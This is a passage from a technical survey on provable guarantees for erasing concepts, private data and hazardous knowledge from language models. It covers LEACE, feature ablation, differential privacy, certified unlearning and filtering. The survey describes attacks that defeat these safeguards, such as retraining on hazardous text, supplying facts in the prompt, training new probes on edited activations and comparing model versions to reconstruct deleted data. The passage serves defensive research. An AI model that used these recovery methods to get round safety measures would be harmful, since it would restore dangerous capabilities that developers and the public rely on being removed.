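LEACE makes the total zero. If the edited activations still differ on average between patients with and without a collapsed lung, the second part is not zero, so the first part can't be zero. He et al. therefore prove that any edit that stops linear predictors from detecting the tube, both overall and within each diagnosis, must also remove the linear signal for the diagnosis.

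They also tested a variant that removes the covariance within each diagnosis group instead of overall. The table shows AUROC scores on new X-rays. The tube scores come from the better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker.

| Prediction | Original | LEACE | Within-group variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the activation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among X-rays with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
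| Collapsed lung, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the activations still revealed information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis did, since the attacker scored 0.771 within diagnosis groups. An auditor who looked only at the overall scores might miss this, because the attacker with only the activation scored 0.804, while someone who knew only the diagnosis could score up to 0.886. The variant gave about the same protection within diagnosis groups and did much less harm to the permitted use, but neither method came close to hiding the tube.

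### What would have to hold for a language model

These theorems can protect a secret in a language model only if the secret is a variable with a label for each example. Ana's email address is a constant, since it stays the same whatever text the model processes. Its covariance with any activation is therefore zero, so every activation formally guards her address, even in a model that outputs it when prompted.

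A researcher could avoid this problem by treating one detail about many people, such as the birth cities in Kaleem's experiment, as a single variable. Fitting an eraser would then require a list of each person's city. But a person's identity determines their birth city, so an activation that was independent of the city could no longer identify the person. A linear eraser might leave the name in place, but later layers could then use the name to look up the city in their weights.

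Virology is harder still because it has no list of possible values. A developer could label passages as virology or not and erase that label. Linear predictors could then no longer detect the topic, but the model's knowledge of particular viruses could remain.

The proof also has to cover all token positions together. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase an object's apparent size after the first block of layers. It edited every token, but the guarantee applied only to the average over tokens. After the next attention step, which combines information from different tokens, a linear probe explained 90.9% of the variation in size, compared with 91.2% without the edit.

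Erasing the concept perfectly from each token's activation separately would not be enough either. Suppose one token's activation holds the first number of the four-point example and another token's holds the second. Each activation is independent of whether the signs agree, but a layer that takes both as input can compute whether they do.

If an edit made all the token activations at one layer jointly independent of the secret, later layers could not recover the secret from them. A linear edit gives no such protection, so Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fit the erasers from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the activations in later layers.

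Belrose and colleagues tested scrubbing by erasing part of speech, such as noun or verb. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, it rose from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than the 2.66 from guessing tokens by how common they are. Erasing random directions made almost no difference. Predicting text depends far less on most secrets than on part of speech, so erasing them should raise error less, but Belrose and colleagues left narrower concepts to later work.

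Finally, the guarantee has to hold for inputs that the developer has never seen. LEACE equalizes the group averages exactly only on the data used to fit it. In a test by He and colleagues on photographs of celebrities, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models, a linear probe scored exactly 0.5 every time on the fitting data, as the theorem requires. On new photographs, linear attackers scored 0.54 to 0.55 on average and nonlinear attackers scored 0.86 to 0.90. More fitting data would bring the linear attackers closer to 0.5. But unusual prompts can produce activations quite unlike any in the fitting data, and the theorem does not cover them because it only concerns averages over that data.

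Even an eraser that met all these conditions would leave the model's weights unchanged, as a clamp does. Certified unlearning aims to limit what the weights themselves can reveal.

### Feature ablation by the same standard

An ordinary sparse-autoencoder ablation does not guarantee even linear protection at the layer where it acts. If a researcher sets the chosen features to zero and keeps the reconstruction error e, the remaining features, with strengths zⱼ and directions dⱼ, leave a covariance with a concept y of

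the sum, over the features not chosen, of Cov(zⱼ, y)dⱼ + Cov(e, y)

This total must be zero to guard the concept against linear predictors. The procedure doesn't ensure this, because the researcher selects features by how active they are on certain texts and never checks the rest of the sum. In the example of Ana and Ben, the email feature has the same strength for both people, so ablating it removes none of the covariance, which is all in the reconstruction error.

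Clamping a feature to a more extreme value doesn't help, because adding a constant doesn't change a covariance. Fixing the feature at −20 for every token gives the same covariance as fixing it at zero, and adding a fixed multiple of a feature direction to every activation, as Qwen-Scope describes, leaves the covariance unchanged. These edits can still change the model's answers greatly, because its later layers were trained on unedited activations. But an attacker can train a new probe on the edited activations.

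Partial suppression has a similar weakness. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) proves that a new linear predictor can compensate for an edit that shrinks activations along some directions without deleting them. For example, if the edit shrinks a number to 2% of its size, the predictor can multiply it by 50.

Ablation has one practical advantage over LEACE, since a developer can suppress a subject without labeling every secret. Without those labels, however, there is no defined secret for a theorem to cover. Ablation also typically acts at one layer, on features that the researcher chose using a sample of text, and it doesn't constrain what several tokens reveal together.

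*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) studies a model that classifies particle collisions. Individual features varied from one autoencoder to another, and ablating single features had little effect, so the researchers tested whole concepts, using both LEACE and groups of features. For concepts with distinct categories, they counted a LEACE erasure as complete only if a new linear probe scored no more than 0.02 above chance on held-out data. A developer could apply the same check to a feature ablation. Passing it would be good evidence of linear erasure at that layer, but the four points in the table above would also pass.

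## Proofs about limiting what training data can reveal

Proofs that a model's weights can reveal only a limited amount about its training data come from work on statistical databases, such as a census. The publishers of these databases want readers to learn about a population but not about particular people.

### Why a useful release always reveals something to someone

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should teach nobody anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful data release can meet this ideal, because readers may combine the release with what they already know.

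In her example, the exact height of Terry Gross, an American radio host, is private. A database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities, and someone knows that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. From this fact alone, that person could learn little about her height, but combining it with the published average gives the exact figure. Leaving Gross out of the database would not protect her privacy, since the average would be much the same.

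Dwork's proof constructs side knowledge of this kind for any useful release. A useful release contains information that readers couldn't have predicted, and an insider who has seen the data can use that information to hide a secret. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, and the release will contain a figure whose last digit, 4, nobody could have guessed. The insider adds the two digits to get 11 and gives the attacker only the last digit of the sum, 1. By itself, the 1 is compatible with every possible secret. Once the release comes out, the attacker sees the 4 and can work out that the secret is 7. The proof also covers releases with random errors, as long as the answers are roughly right.

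Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key that the attacker lacks. With a database or a public chatbot, the reader and the attacker may be the same person.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give a fuller proof and concede that its attacker is arguably contrived. They think that "the obstacle is usefulness itself" and that any promise of protection must take side knowledge into account, but not that protecting data is hopeless. Limiting what a release adds to the attacker's knowledge isn't enough, because releasing the average height does add Gross's height. Glukhov and colleagues' limit on leakage avoids this problem only by restricting itself to a stated class of starting beliefs.

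### Rebuilding a dataset from approximate answers

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that small errors in published figures often don't protect the people in a dataset. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) explains the proof for an attacker who knows everything about those people except one yes-or-no fact.

Suppose an attacker wants to learn which of a hospital's patients have diabetes. The attacker can ask how many patients in any group have it, and the hospital's answers are off by at most E. After asking about every possible group, the attacker picks any list of diagnoses that fits all the answers to within E. This list is wrong about at most 4E patients.

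To see why, suppose the list were wrong about more than 4E patients. It would then either miss more than 2E patients who have diabetes or wrongly include more than 2E who don't. For that group, the list's total would differ from the true total by more than 2E. But both totals are within E of the hospital's answer for the group, so they can't differ by more than 2E.

With 100 patients and errors of up to 5, the attacker therefore gets at least 80 diagnoses right. This attack is impractical because 100 patients form about 10³⁰ possible groups. Dinur and Nissim also found an efficient attack, in which the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of patients. It works only if the errors are well below the square root of the number of patients, which is 100 for a hospital with 10,000 patients.

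Such attacks also work in practice. Researchers rebuilt data held in Diffix, a commercial system designed to prevent this. The US Census Bureau carried out a larger demonstration in 2018, which led it to adopt differential privacy for the 2020 census.

Preventing reconstruction is not enough to make data private. If a publisher calculated every answer from a random half of the records, nobody could rebuild the other half, but the answers might expose everyone in the sample.

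### Differential privacy

Dwork's alternative to Dalenius's ideal compares two releases, one made with a person's record and one made without it. Let K be a procedure, with some randomness in it, that turns a dataset into a release. K gives ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and any set S of possible releases,

Pr[K(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ S]

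A hospital can achieve this for a count of patients with diabetes by adding random noise. One patient's record changes the count by at most 1. The hospital uses noise that becomes exp(ε) times less likely with each unit of distance from zero, so moving the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published figure by at most that factor. At ε = 0.1, the noise has an average size of 10, which hardly matters for a count of 5,000 but makes a count of 5 unreliable. If the hospital answers several questions, their values of ε add up, so a fixed total ε limits how many accurate answers it can give.

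Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that Ana's record is in the data, or odds of 1 to 99. At ε = 1, any release is at most exp(1), or about 2.72, times as likely with her record as without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the release can raise the odds to at most 2.72 to 99, a probability of about 2.7%.

The bound holds even if the attacker knows every other record and has unlimited computing power. It also holds whatever the attacker does with the release, because the inequality applies to every set of possible releases. If the release is a model's weights, the bound covers probing, retraining and attacks nobody has thought of yet.

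The bound guarantees only that the attacker would have been almost as likely to learn Gross's height if her record had not been in the database, so the attacker may still learn it.

### Why the bound doesn't cover widespread knowledge

The inequality covers a change to one record. If c records contain the same fact, changing all of them takes c steps, and each step can multiply a probability by up to exp(ε), so the bound for the whole group is exp(cε). The table applies this bound, with ε = 0.1, to someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that the training data include a certain set of documents.

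| Documents in the set | Combined ε | Highest level the 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 1 | 2.7% |
| 50 | 5 | 60% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 100 | effectively 100% |

When 1,000 documents share a piece of information, the bound gives no guarantee that it stays hidden. Dwork expects this, because the aim is to publish information about large groups. Differential privacy is designed to allow a model to reveal knowledge of virology, which thousands of documents share. An email address that appears at the bottom of 1,000 messages gets no more protection than that knowledge does.

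A developer can choose a larger unit of protection, for example by treating everything one person wrote as a single record. The guarantee then covers all of that person's messages together, but not what other people wrote about them. For virology, the unit would have to be every document on the subject. A strong bound at that level would make the model behave almost as if it had been trained on none of those documents, so there would be no point in including them.

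### VaultGemma

Google has trained one language model, VaultGemma, from scratch under such a bound. Google released the 1-billion-parameter model in September 2025 and trained it on the same mixture of text as Gemma 2. At each training step, the system calculates how each example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then sums the changes and adds random noise.

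According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), the model satisfies ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. (This version of the definition adds δ, a small allowance, to the right side of the inequality.) Suppose that a private telephone number appears in only one sequence, and that an attacker can question and retrain the model as much as they like. If their procedure would find the number one time in a million from a model trained without that sequence, it will find it from VaultGemma at most about 7.4 times in a million, since exp(2) is about 7.4. This is a guarantee in the strict sense, and it holds even against people who have the weights.

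Repeated text weakens the guarantee considerably, because each copy counts as a separate record. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, though for most sources it was fewer than three. The limit in the example rises to about 55 in a million for a sequence that appears twice. For one that appears seven times, the combined ε is 14, and the calculated limit exceeds 100%. The same number may also appear in different documents.

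Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma: The world's most capable differentially private LLM* that the model "essentially does not know" a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally provide one that occurs in many. Google gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Google detected no memorization, while every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

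The protection reduces model performance. The table gives percentage scores for VaultGemma, Gemma 3 1B (which Google treats as VaultGemma's counterpart without differential privacy), and GPT-2 (from 2019).

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
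| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Performance drops most on trivia, as expected, because many trivia answers appear in few documents. Other differences between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 may explain some of the gap.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that models trained this way make more false statements rather than simply omitting what they failed to learn. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J 6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 on AI topics, most of them too recent to have been in the model's earlier training data. When the model then wrote articles on these topics, the original articles supported 37.7% of its claims after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 32.9%.

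At ε = 8, the formal bound allows a probability to grow almost 3,000-fold, yet the model seems to have learned almost nothing from the new articles. Ramesh and colleagues also found that a fact had to recur several times before a privately trained model learned it. The bound is therefore much looser than typical behavior. A record may be safer in practice than the theorem guarantees, but a developer can promise only the protection that the theorem covers.

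VaultGemma was the largest open model of its kind when it came out, and Google Research's list of posts up to July 2026 shows no successor. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk (Sinha, 2026), covered fine-tuning with differential privacy, which protects a company's own documents when it adapts an existing model. The VaultGemma report warns that this can create a false sense of security, because it does not protect the data used in the original training.

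### Certified unlearning

Differential privacy has to be in place before training starts. For models that already exist, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined a guarantee for deletion. Let A be the training algorithm, D the training data, F the part to forget and U the unlearning method. U is certified if, for every set S of possible weights,

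Pr[U(A(D)) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[A(D without F) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. In other words, nobody can reliably tell the unlearned model from one retrained without F. If ε and δ are both zero, the two are statistically identical, which is called exact unlearning. Retraining from scratch achieves this by definition.

A certificate with small ε and δ would largely determine the results of the recovery tests in advance. Retraining an unlearned model could recover the deleted records at most slightly more often than the same attack on a model never trained on them. The certificate would not stop a model from inferring a fact from the documents left in its training data, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

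Guo and colleagues built a certified method for removing a training record's influence from a linear classifier with a convex loss. Such a model has a single best set of weights, and deleting one record moves it a short, predictable distance. The method uses the slope and curvature of the loss to move the weights close to the new best set. The developer adds random noise during the original training to hide the small remaining gap.

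A model trained with differential privacy meets the definition without further work, because no single record affected it much. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) note in *Abstract Gradient Training* that this often reduces performance too much. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) show in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning can work with less noise, because differential privacy must hold for the worst possible dataset, whereas an unlearned model only has to resemble one retrained on the data that actually remain.

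Deleting one person from a list of ages between 0 and 100 can move the median by 50 years if half the people are newborns and half are 100, and differential privacy needs enough noise to hide that change. But if 101 people remain after the deletion and the middle three are 49, 50 and 51, the deletion moved the median by at most half a year.

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, set the amount of noise separately for each record. During training, they track how much each record moves the weights at each step. If every later step halves the gap between the actual model and one trained without the record, a record that moved the weights by 4 units at each of three steps leaves a gap of at most 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units. To delete the record, they train for a few more steps on the remaining data, which shrinks the gap further,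 and then add enough noise to hide what remains. The noise they needed varied about tenfold between records.

These proofs cover smooth convex problems. If the original training was noisy, they cover only ridge regression, a form of linear regression. Each certificate covers one deletion request, not a series. The amount of noise also reveals a little about the deleted record.

Another 2026 result deals with an attacker who changes the weights. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Unlearnability and Unlearning for Model Dememorization*, prove a bound on "dememorization depth", meaning how well a model can perform on the forgotten data after a limited change. They make many copies of the unlearned model, add random noise of size σ to the weights of each, and measure the copies' accuracy on the forgotten data. The attacker may then shift the weights by a distance of up to η in any direction.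 For a bound that holds with probability q, they take the accuracy that a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + η/σ)

of the unshifted copies stay below, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With q = 90% and η = σ, the share is 98.9%. With η = 3σ it is 99.999%, so estimating the bound would take well over 100,000 copies.

This is one of the few proofs that directly address relearning, but it covers only small changes to the weights, and only if random noise is also added to the changed weights. An attacker would leave out the noise and could retrain for longer. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a bound measured on one model holds for models produced by certified unlearning with probability at least exp(−ε)(p − δ), where p is the chance that a retrained model is within η of the measured model. At ε = 1, this lower bound on the probability is at most 37%. For large networks it may be close to zero,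 because training runs that start from different random weights usually end far apart.

### When deleting one record exposes another

Even perfect retraining can reveal private information, including about people who never asked for a deletion. Suppose a company publishes the median of five salaries, which are $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000. Alice, who earns $70,000, withdraws her data. The company recomputes the median from the remaining four salaries, using the lower of the middle two, so the published figure changes from $50,000 to $40,000 and reveals someone else's salary.

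Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, use an example of this kind but admit that an exact median isn't private even before any deletions. Their theorem therefore concerns a task that an algorithm can perform with differential privacy as long as nobody deletes anything. Once the data holder honors deletions by perfect retraining, an attacker who controls a few records can rebuild almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one by one.

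A simpler version of the attack, which needs many more records, shows how this can happen. The data holder publishes roughly how many ID numbers occur 2, 5, 8 or any other number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The attacker has added three records with Ben's ID number and now deletes two of them. If Ben has a record of his own, his number now occurs twice and is counted; otherwise it occurs once and isn't counted. By doing this for many people at once, the attacker learns roughly how many members of any chosen group are in the data, which is what Dinur and Nissim's attack needs.

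The task is artificial, and the attacker must see a new result after each round of deletions. But the theorem applies to every definition that perfect retraining satisfies, including certified unlearning. A developer who published new weights after each deletion request would give attackers the same kind of before-and-after comparison. Cohen and colleagues propose requiring instead that someone who sees the first model and then requests deletions learn nothing about the remaining records beyond what that model and the deleted values reveal.

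### Certificates at the scale of language models

The usual proofs of certified unlearning assume a convex loss or a limit on each record's influence. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) states that these guarantees do not transfer to language models when training adjusts all the weights. A large network has many sets of weights that work about equally well. Training without a deleted document could produce a quite different set, and nobody has a useful limit on how far apart the two sets could be.

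One approach to exact unlearning splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion requires retraining only one of them. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, conclude that such methods are generally impractical at modern scale, where even partial retraining takes too much compute, and that developers can't apply them to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

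A developer can obtain a certificate for a neural network by restricting the size of its weights and then fine-tuning on the remaining data with added noise until the result hardly depends on the starting weights. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) points out that if the proof has to hold for any starting weights, it also has to hold for random ones. A method that guaranteed a good model after 1,000 steps from any start would therefore also train a good model from scratch in 1,000 steps, so it could not be faster than the fastest possible retraining.

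The networks in published tests are small. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results on three image classifiers. The largest, ResNet-18, has about 11 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as VaultGemma. After unlearning, its score differed from a retrained model's by about 4 points.

Audits can't replace a proof. The tests in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) give a lower bound on the true ε. A high bound is evidence that a guarantee is weak or absent, but a low bound doesn't prove that the true ε is low, just as a failed recovery attempt doesn't prove that the information is gone.

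### Why feature ablation earns none of these certificates

Certified unlearning requires a proven limit on how far the edited model is from one retrained without the unwanted documents, and usually added noise to hide the remaining difference. Feature ablation provides neither. It leaves the weights unchanged, so they still differ from the retrained model's weights by the full effect of those documents.

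A provider that keeps the weights private could aim for a weaker certificate covering only the model's answers. A low rate of disclosure would not be enough for this. Suppose an ablated model gives out an address once in 10,000 attempts, while a retrained model would produce it by chance once in a billion. The ratio is 100,000, so if δ is negligible, ε must be at least 11.5. The ablated model might also avoid the address more strongly than a retrained one would, as Kaleem found with other unlearning methods. That is also a difference under the definition.

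Better features would not solve this. Ablation works on a finished model without reference to how the developer trained it, but *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) explains that any security proof for such a method must still depend on the particular training algorithm. A method certified for every possible training algorithm would have to produce nearly the same result from the real model as from a dummy model with all its weights at zero, so it could make no real use of what the model had learned. A method that always returned the dummy would pass this test, so a certificate also needs a proof that the model still works. To certify an ablation, a researcher would have to show how the unwanted documents changed the weights during training, and that the ablation cancels this change to within a known distance. Choosing features by how active they are on sample texts gives no information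 about either.

For a subject such as virology, the definition must also list the documents to forget. The reference model would be trained without them, and each document on the list adds to the distance that the proof has to bound.

A developer could ablate features in a model that already has a guarantee, such as VaultGemma. The guarantee would still hold as long as the developer chose the features without using the training data again, but it would come entirely from how Google trained the model.

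## What a guarantee for dangerous knowledge would have to state

Differential privacy and certified unlearning protect records that a developer can list, but the records that convey a subject such as virology are hard to list. A guarantee for dangerous knowledge might instead read like this invented example: "A biology graduate with the model's weights, a search engine and $10,000 for computing will answer at most 1% more of the questions on a confidential list than the same graduate would without the model."

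A guarantee would have to specify a secret, an attacker, a baseline and a bound. It would also have to hold across many prompts and later versions of the model, and someone other than the developer would need a way to check it.

### The secret

Researchers have defined the protected information as a set of test questions, a set of documents or a single fact. For virology, they usually choose the WMDP questions. *Deep Ignorance* does so too, and acknowledges that any precise line between acceptable and unacceptable answers tends to leave gray areas that people can exploit.

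Certified unlearning needs a list of documents, so someone has to decide which ones belong on it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that a classifier built for *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

Deeb and Roger's definition requires that the edited weights contain no information about the answer. This suits a fact that could easily have been different, such as a founding date. It is harder to apply to how a virus enters a cell, because changing that fact would change much of the related biology.

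Removing a model's knowledge of one subject also damages its knowledge of related subjects. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, removed hazardous biology knowledge from three models. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the fall in MMLU scores. A guarantee should therefore also state what the model must still be able to do.

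### The attacker

An attacker's side knowledge is hard to specify. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) ranks possible leaks from medical models by how much the user must already know about the patient and how much the model reveals. In one scenario, a user who knows nothing about any patient asks for a typical brain scan and gets a near-copy of a real patient's scan. The scan has no name on it, so the user can identify the patient only by matching it to other information.

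A similar ranking would help with dangerous knowledge, because a model that corrects one step for an expert poses a different risk from one that teaches a beginner the whole procedure. But the ranking depends on judgment, and a proof would need a precise list of what each attacker knows.

The attacker's computing power is easier to state. In *Deep Ignorance*, the simulated attacker retrained a model on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, which took about 17 hours on two H200 graphics processors. But these figures describe a test, and no theorem covers attackers up to that limit. The proved bound on dememorization depth limits how far an attacker may move the weights, and that distance doesn't translate into money or hours.

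### A model that never saw the material

The obvious baseline is a model trained without the dangerous documents, and *Deep Ignorance* tested how much protection that provides. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The stronger filter discarded any document with two or more terms from a list of suspicious words, about 8% of all documents. A milder version used a classifier to put some harmless documents back in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training, and the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

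The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards after ordinary training. Retraining the filtered models on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't raise their scores on hazardous biology.

The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. The team had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant abstract. As Shumailov and colleagues argued, a guarantee that uses filtered models as its baseline would not cover information that a user supplies.

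Filtering may also work less well on today's models than the experiment suggests. The most capable models in the experiment scored about 50% on WMDP biology without filtering, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the open-weight models that Jin and colleagues tested, scores 83%. A more capable model might infer more of the missing facts from the text that remains, as GPT-3.5 did with the hidden cities.

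A model never trained on the dangerous knowledge is still valuable as a control. When the *Deep Ignorance* team searched for changes to the hidden layers that would draw out answers, the filtered models' multiple-choice scores rose surprisingly far, but their scores did not rise when they could not see the options. The team suspects that the search helped the models guess among the options. Without the filtered models, a researcher could easily have mistaken this improvement for recovered knowledge.

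The alternative baseline is a person with a search engine. Glukhov and colleagues' measure of leakage comes close, because it starts from what the user already believes. *Deep Ignorance* argues that a model with a search tool may add little, since the person could search directly. This is a fair point about people who can understand what they find, but a beginner may need the model to explain it. Measuring how much the model adds would require trials with people, and the result would go out of date as search engines and other public models improved.

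### Confining a subject to weights that can be deleted

Filtering has to catch dangerous documents before training. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to train on the documents but store what the model learns from them in designated weights, which the developer can delete afterward.

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. In a model with 254 million parameters, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads (which move information between tokens) and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Documents labeled as biology could change only the reserved weights. On some of the other text, they switched the reserved weights off so the model had to learn to work without them. They trained the whole network as usual on the remaining text. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

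They trained this model on Wikipedia and then measured how much retraining it took to restore an ordinary model's performance on biology.

| Method | Retraining steps | Tokens of biology text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related fields | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

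The method also tolerates labeling errors. In a smaller model from which Spanish was meant to be removed, the remaining weights learned only as much from 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from about 965,000. Once the reserved weights specialize in a subject, unlabeled text on that subject mostly changes them too. Masking needs 5% to 6% more computing power than ordinary training to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues expect that masking, like filtering, will be vulnerable when the prompt supplies the missing information. Their models are also very small by current standards.

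If every document had a correct label and the two kinds of text trained separate weights, the biology articles could not influence the remaining weights, and the result would match perfect filtering. Unlabeled text breaks this separation because it passes through the whole network, so what the reserved weights have learned affects how the remaining weights change.

With feature ablation, a researcher looks for the directions that represent a subject after training and may miss some. A developer can instead confine most of the knowledge to certain weights during training and then delete them, so nobody can switch them back on. But the developer has to choose the subject before training begins.

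Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to models that are already trained. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. REX adds eight experts to each layer, copied from existing experts that hazardous text activates more than ordinary text does. In further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts and the routers that assign tokens to experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses a light version of RMU to suppress any hazardous knowledge that remains.

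The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP biology before and after further training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Model | Original | REX, before | REX, after | RMU, before | RMU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 44.1 | 78.3 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 37.4 | 82.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 60.8 |

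These are by far the largest models in this line of work, but the comparison gives REX an advantage. Jin and colleagues put the new experts back before the further training and removed them again afterward, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that returned, while the RMU models had no such protection. The training text also excluded the life sciences. The results show that a developer can keep improving a model before releasing it, but they don't show what an outsider could recover by retraining the released weights.

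Deletion also accounted for only part of the reduction. In Intern-S2, removing the new experts lowered the biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step then lowered it to 29.6%. Much of the reduction in that model may therefore be suppression, which would help explain why its score recovered the most.

### A bound on average behavior

Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, prove a bound that is weaker than certified unlearning but easier to obtain. It limits how far a classifier's answers are, on average, from those of an ideal classifier that reflects only the data to be kept. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is the average, over the ideal classifier's answers, of

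log(ideal probability ÷ actual probability)

They first build two simple statistical models, or proxies. The proxy p̂ describes all the data, and p̂ᵣ describes only the data to be kept. They then adjust the original classifier's score for each answer y to an input x:

new score = original score + η × (log p̂ᵣ(y | x) − log p̂(y | x))

The adjustment lowers the score of any answer that the proxies consider less likely without the unwanted data. The number η sets its strength. The new average divergence from the ideal is exactly

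old divergence + Z(η) + η × (error of p̂ᵣ − error of p̂)

Each proxy's error is its average divergence from the ideal. Z(η) is a correction that keeps the probabilities adding up to 1, and a developer can estimate it from data. Dine and Furon choose the largest η at which Z(η) is not positive. If p̂ᵣ is also closer to the ideal than p̂ is, the last term is not positive either, so the divergence cannot rise.

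The theorem thus guarantees that the edit does not move the classifier further from the ideal on average. A second theorem bounds the edited classifier's distance from the ideal, but this bound includes the proxies' errors and the original classifier's training error. A developer can check only part of the condition on the proxies, and in the experiments weak proxies sometimes violated it. If the check fails, the method sets η to zero and leaves the classifier unchanged.

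Dine and Furon tested the method on small image classifiers. In one test, a classifier that sorted pictures into vehicles and animals had to forget airplanes. With one of the proxies, the divergence on the forgotten pictures fell from 5.0 to 0.48 nats, compared with about 0.01 between two independently retrained classifiers. Standard unlearning methods given similar computing time did considerably worse.

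To apply this to virology, a developer would need a proxy that predicts what a language model would write if it had never read about viruses. Building a good one may be as hard as the original problem. If the adjustment runs as an extra step, anyone with the weights can skip it, just as they can skip a clamp. Dine and Furon offer a way to train the adjustment into the weights, but their theorems don't bound how much retraining could recover.

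A small average divergence also doesn't rule out rare but serious leaks. Suppose the ideal model never gives out a certain recipe, and the real model gives it out in 1% of its answers but otherwise behaves identically. The divergence is −ln(0.99), or about 0.01 nats, as small as the difference between the two retrained image classifiers.

### Many questions, edits and attacks

In the recipe example, someone who asked 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting the recipe at least once. The divergence of 100 independent answers is 100 times that of one answer, or about 1 nat. A guarantee about answers must therefore state a maximum number of questions, as Glukhov and colleagues' definition does.

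A guarantee would also have to cover comparisons between successive versions of an edited model. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) reviews attacks that reconstruct deleted text by comparing a model's answers before and after unlearning. A separate bound on each version would not cover this comparison.

Defenses that work against separate attacks may also fail when the attacks are combined. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data protected models against retraining but didn't stop them from using information in abstracts supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text, stopped models from using the abstracts but failed under retraining. No defense held against both attacks at once, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

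### Checking the claim from outside

Tiwary and colleagues argue that a provider should be able to give evidence that it has honored a deletion request. They compare the original model with the unlearned one by calculating, for each answer,

gap = average over tokens of (log of original probability − log of unlearned probability)

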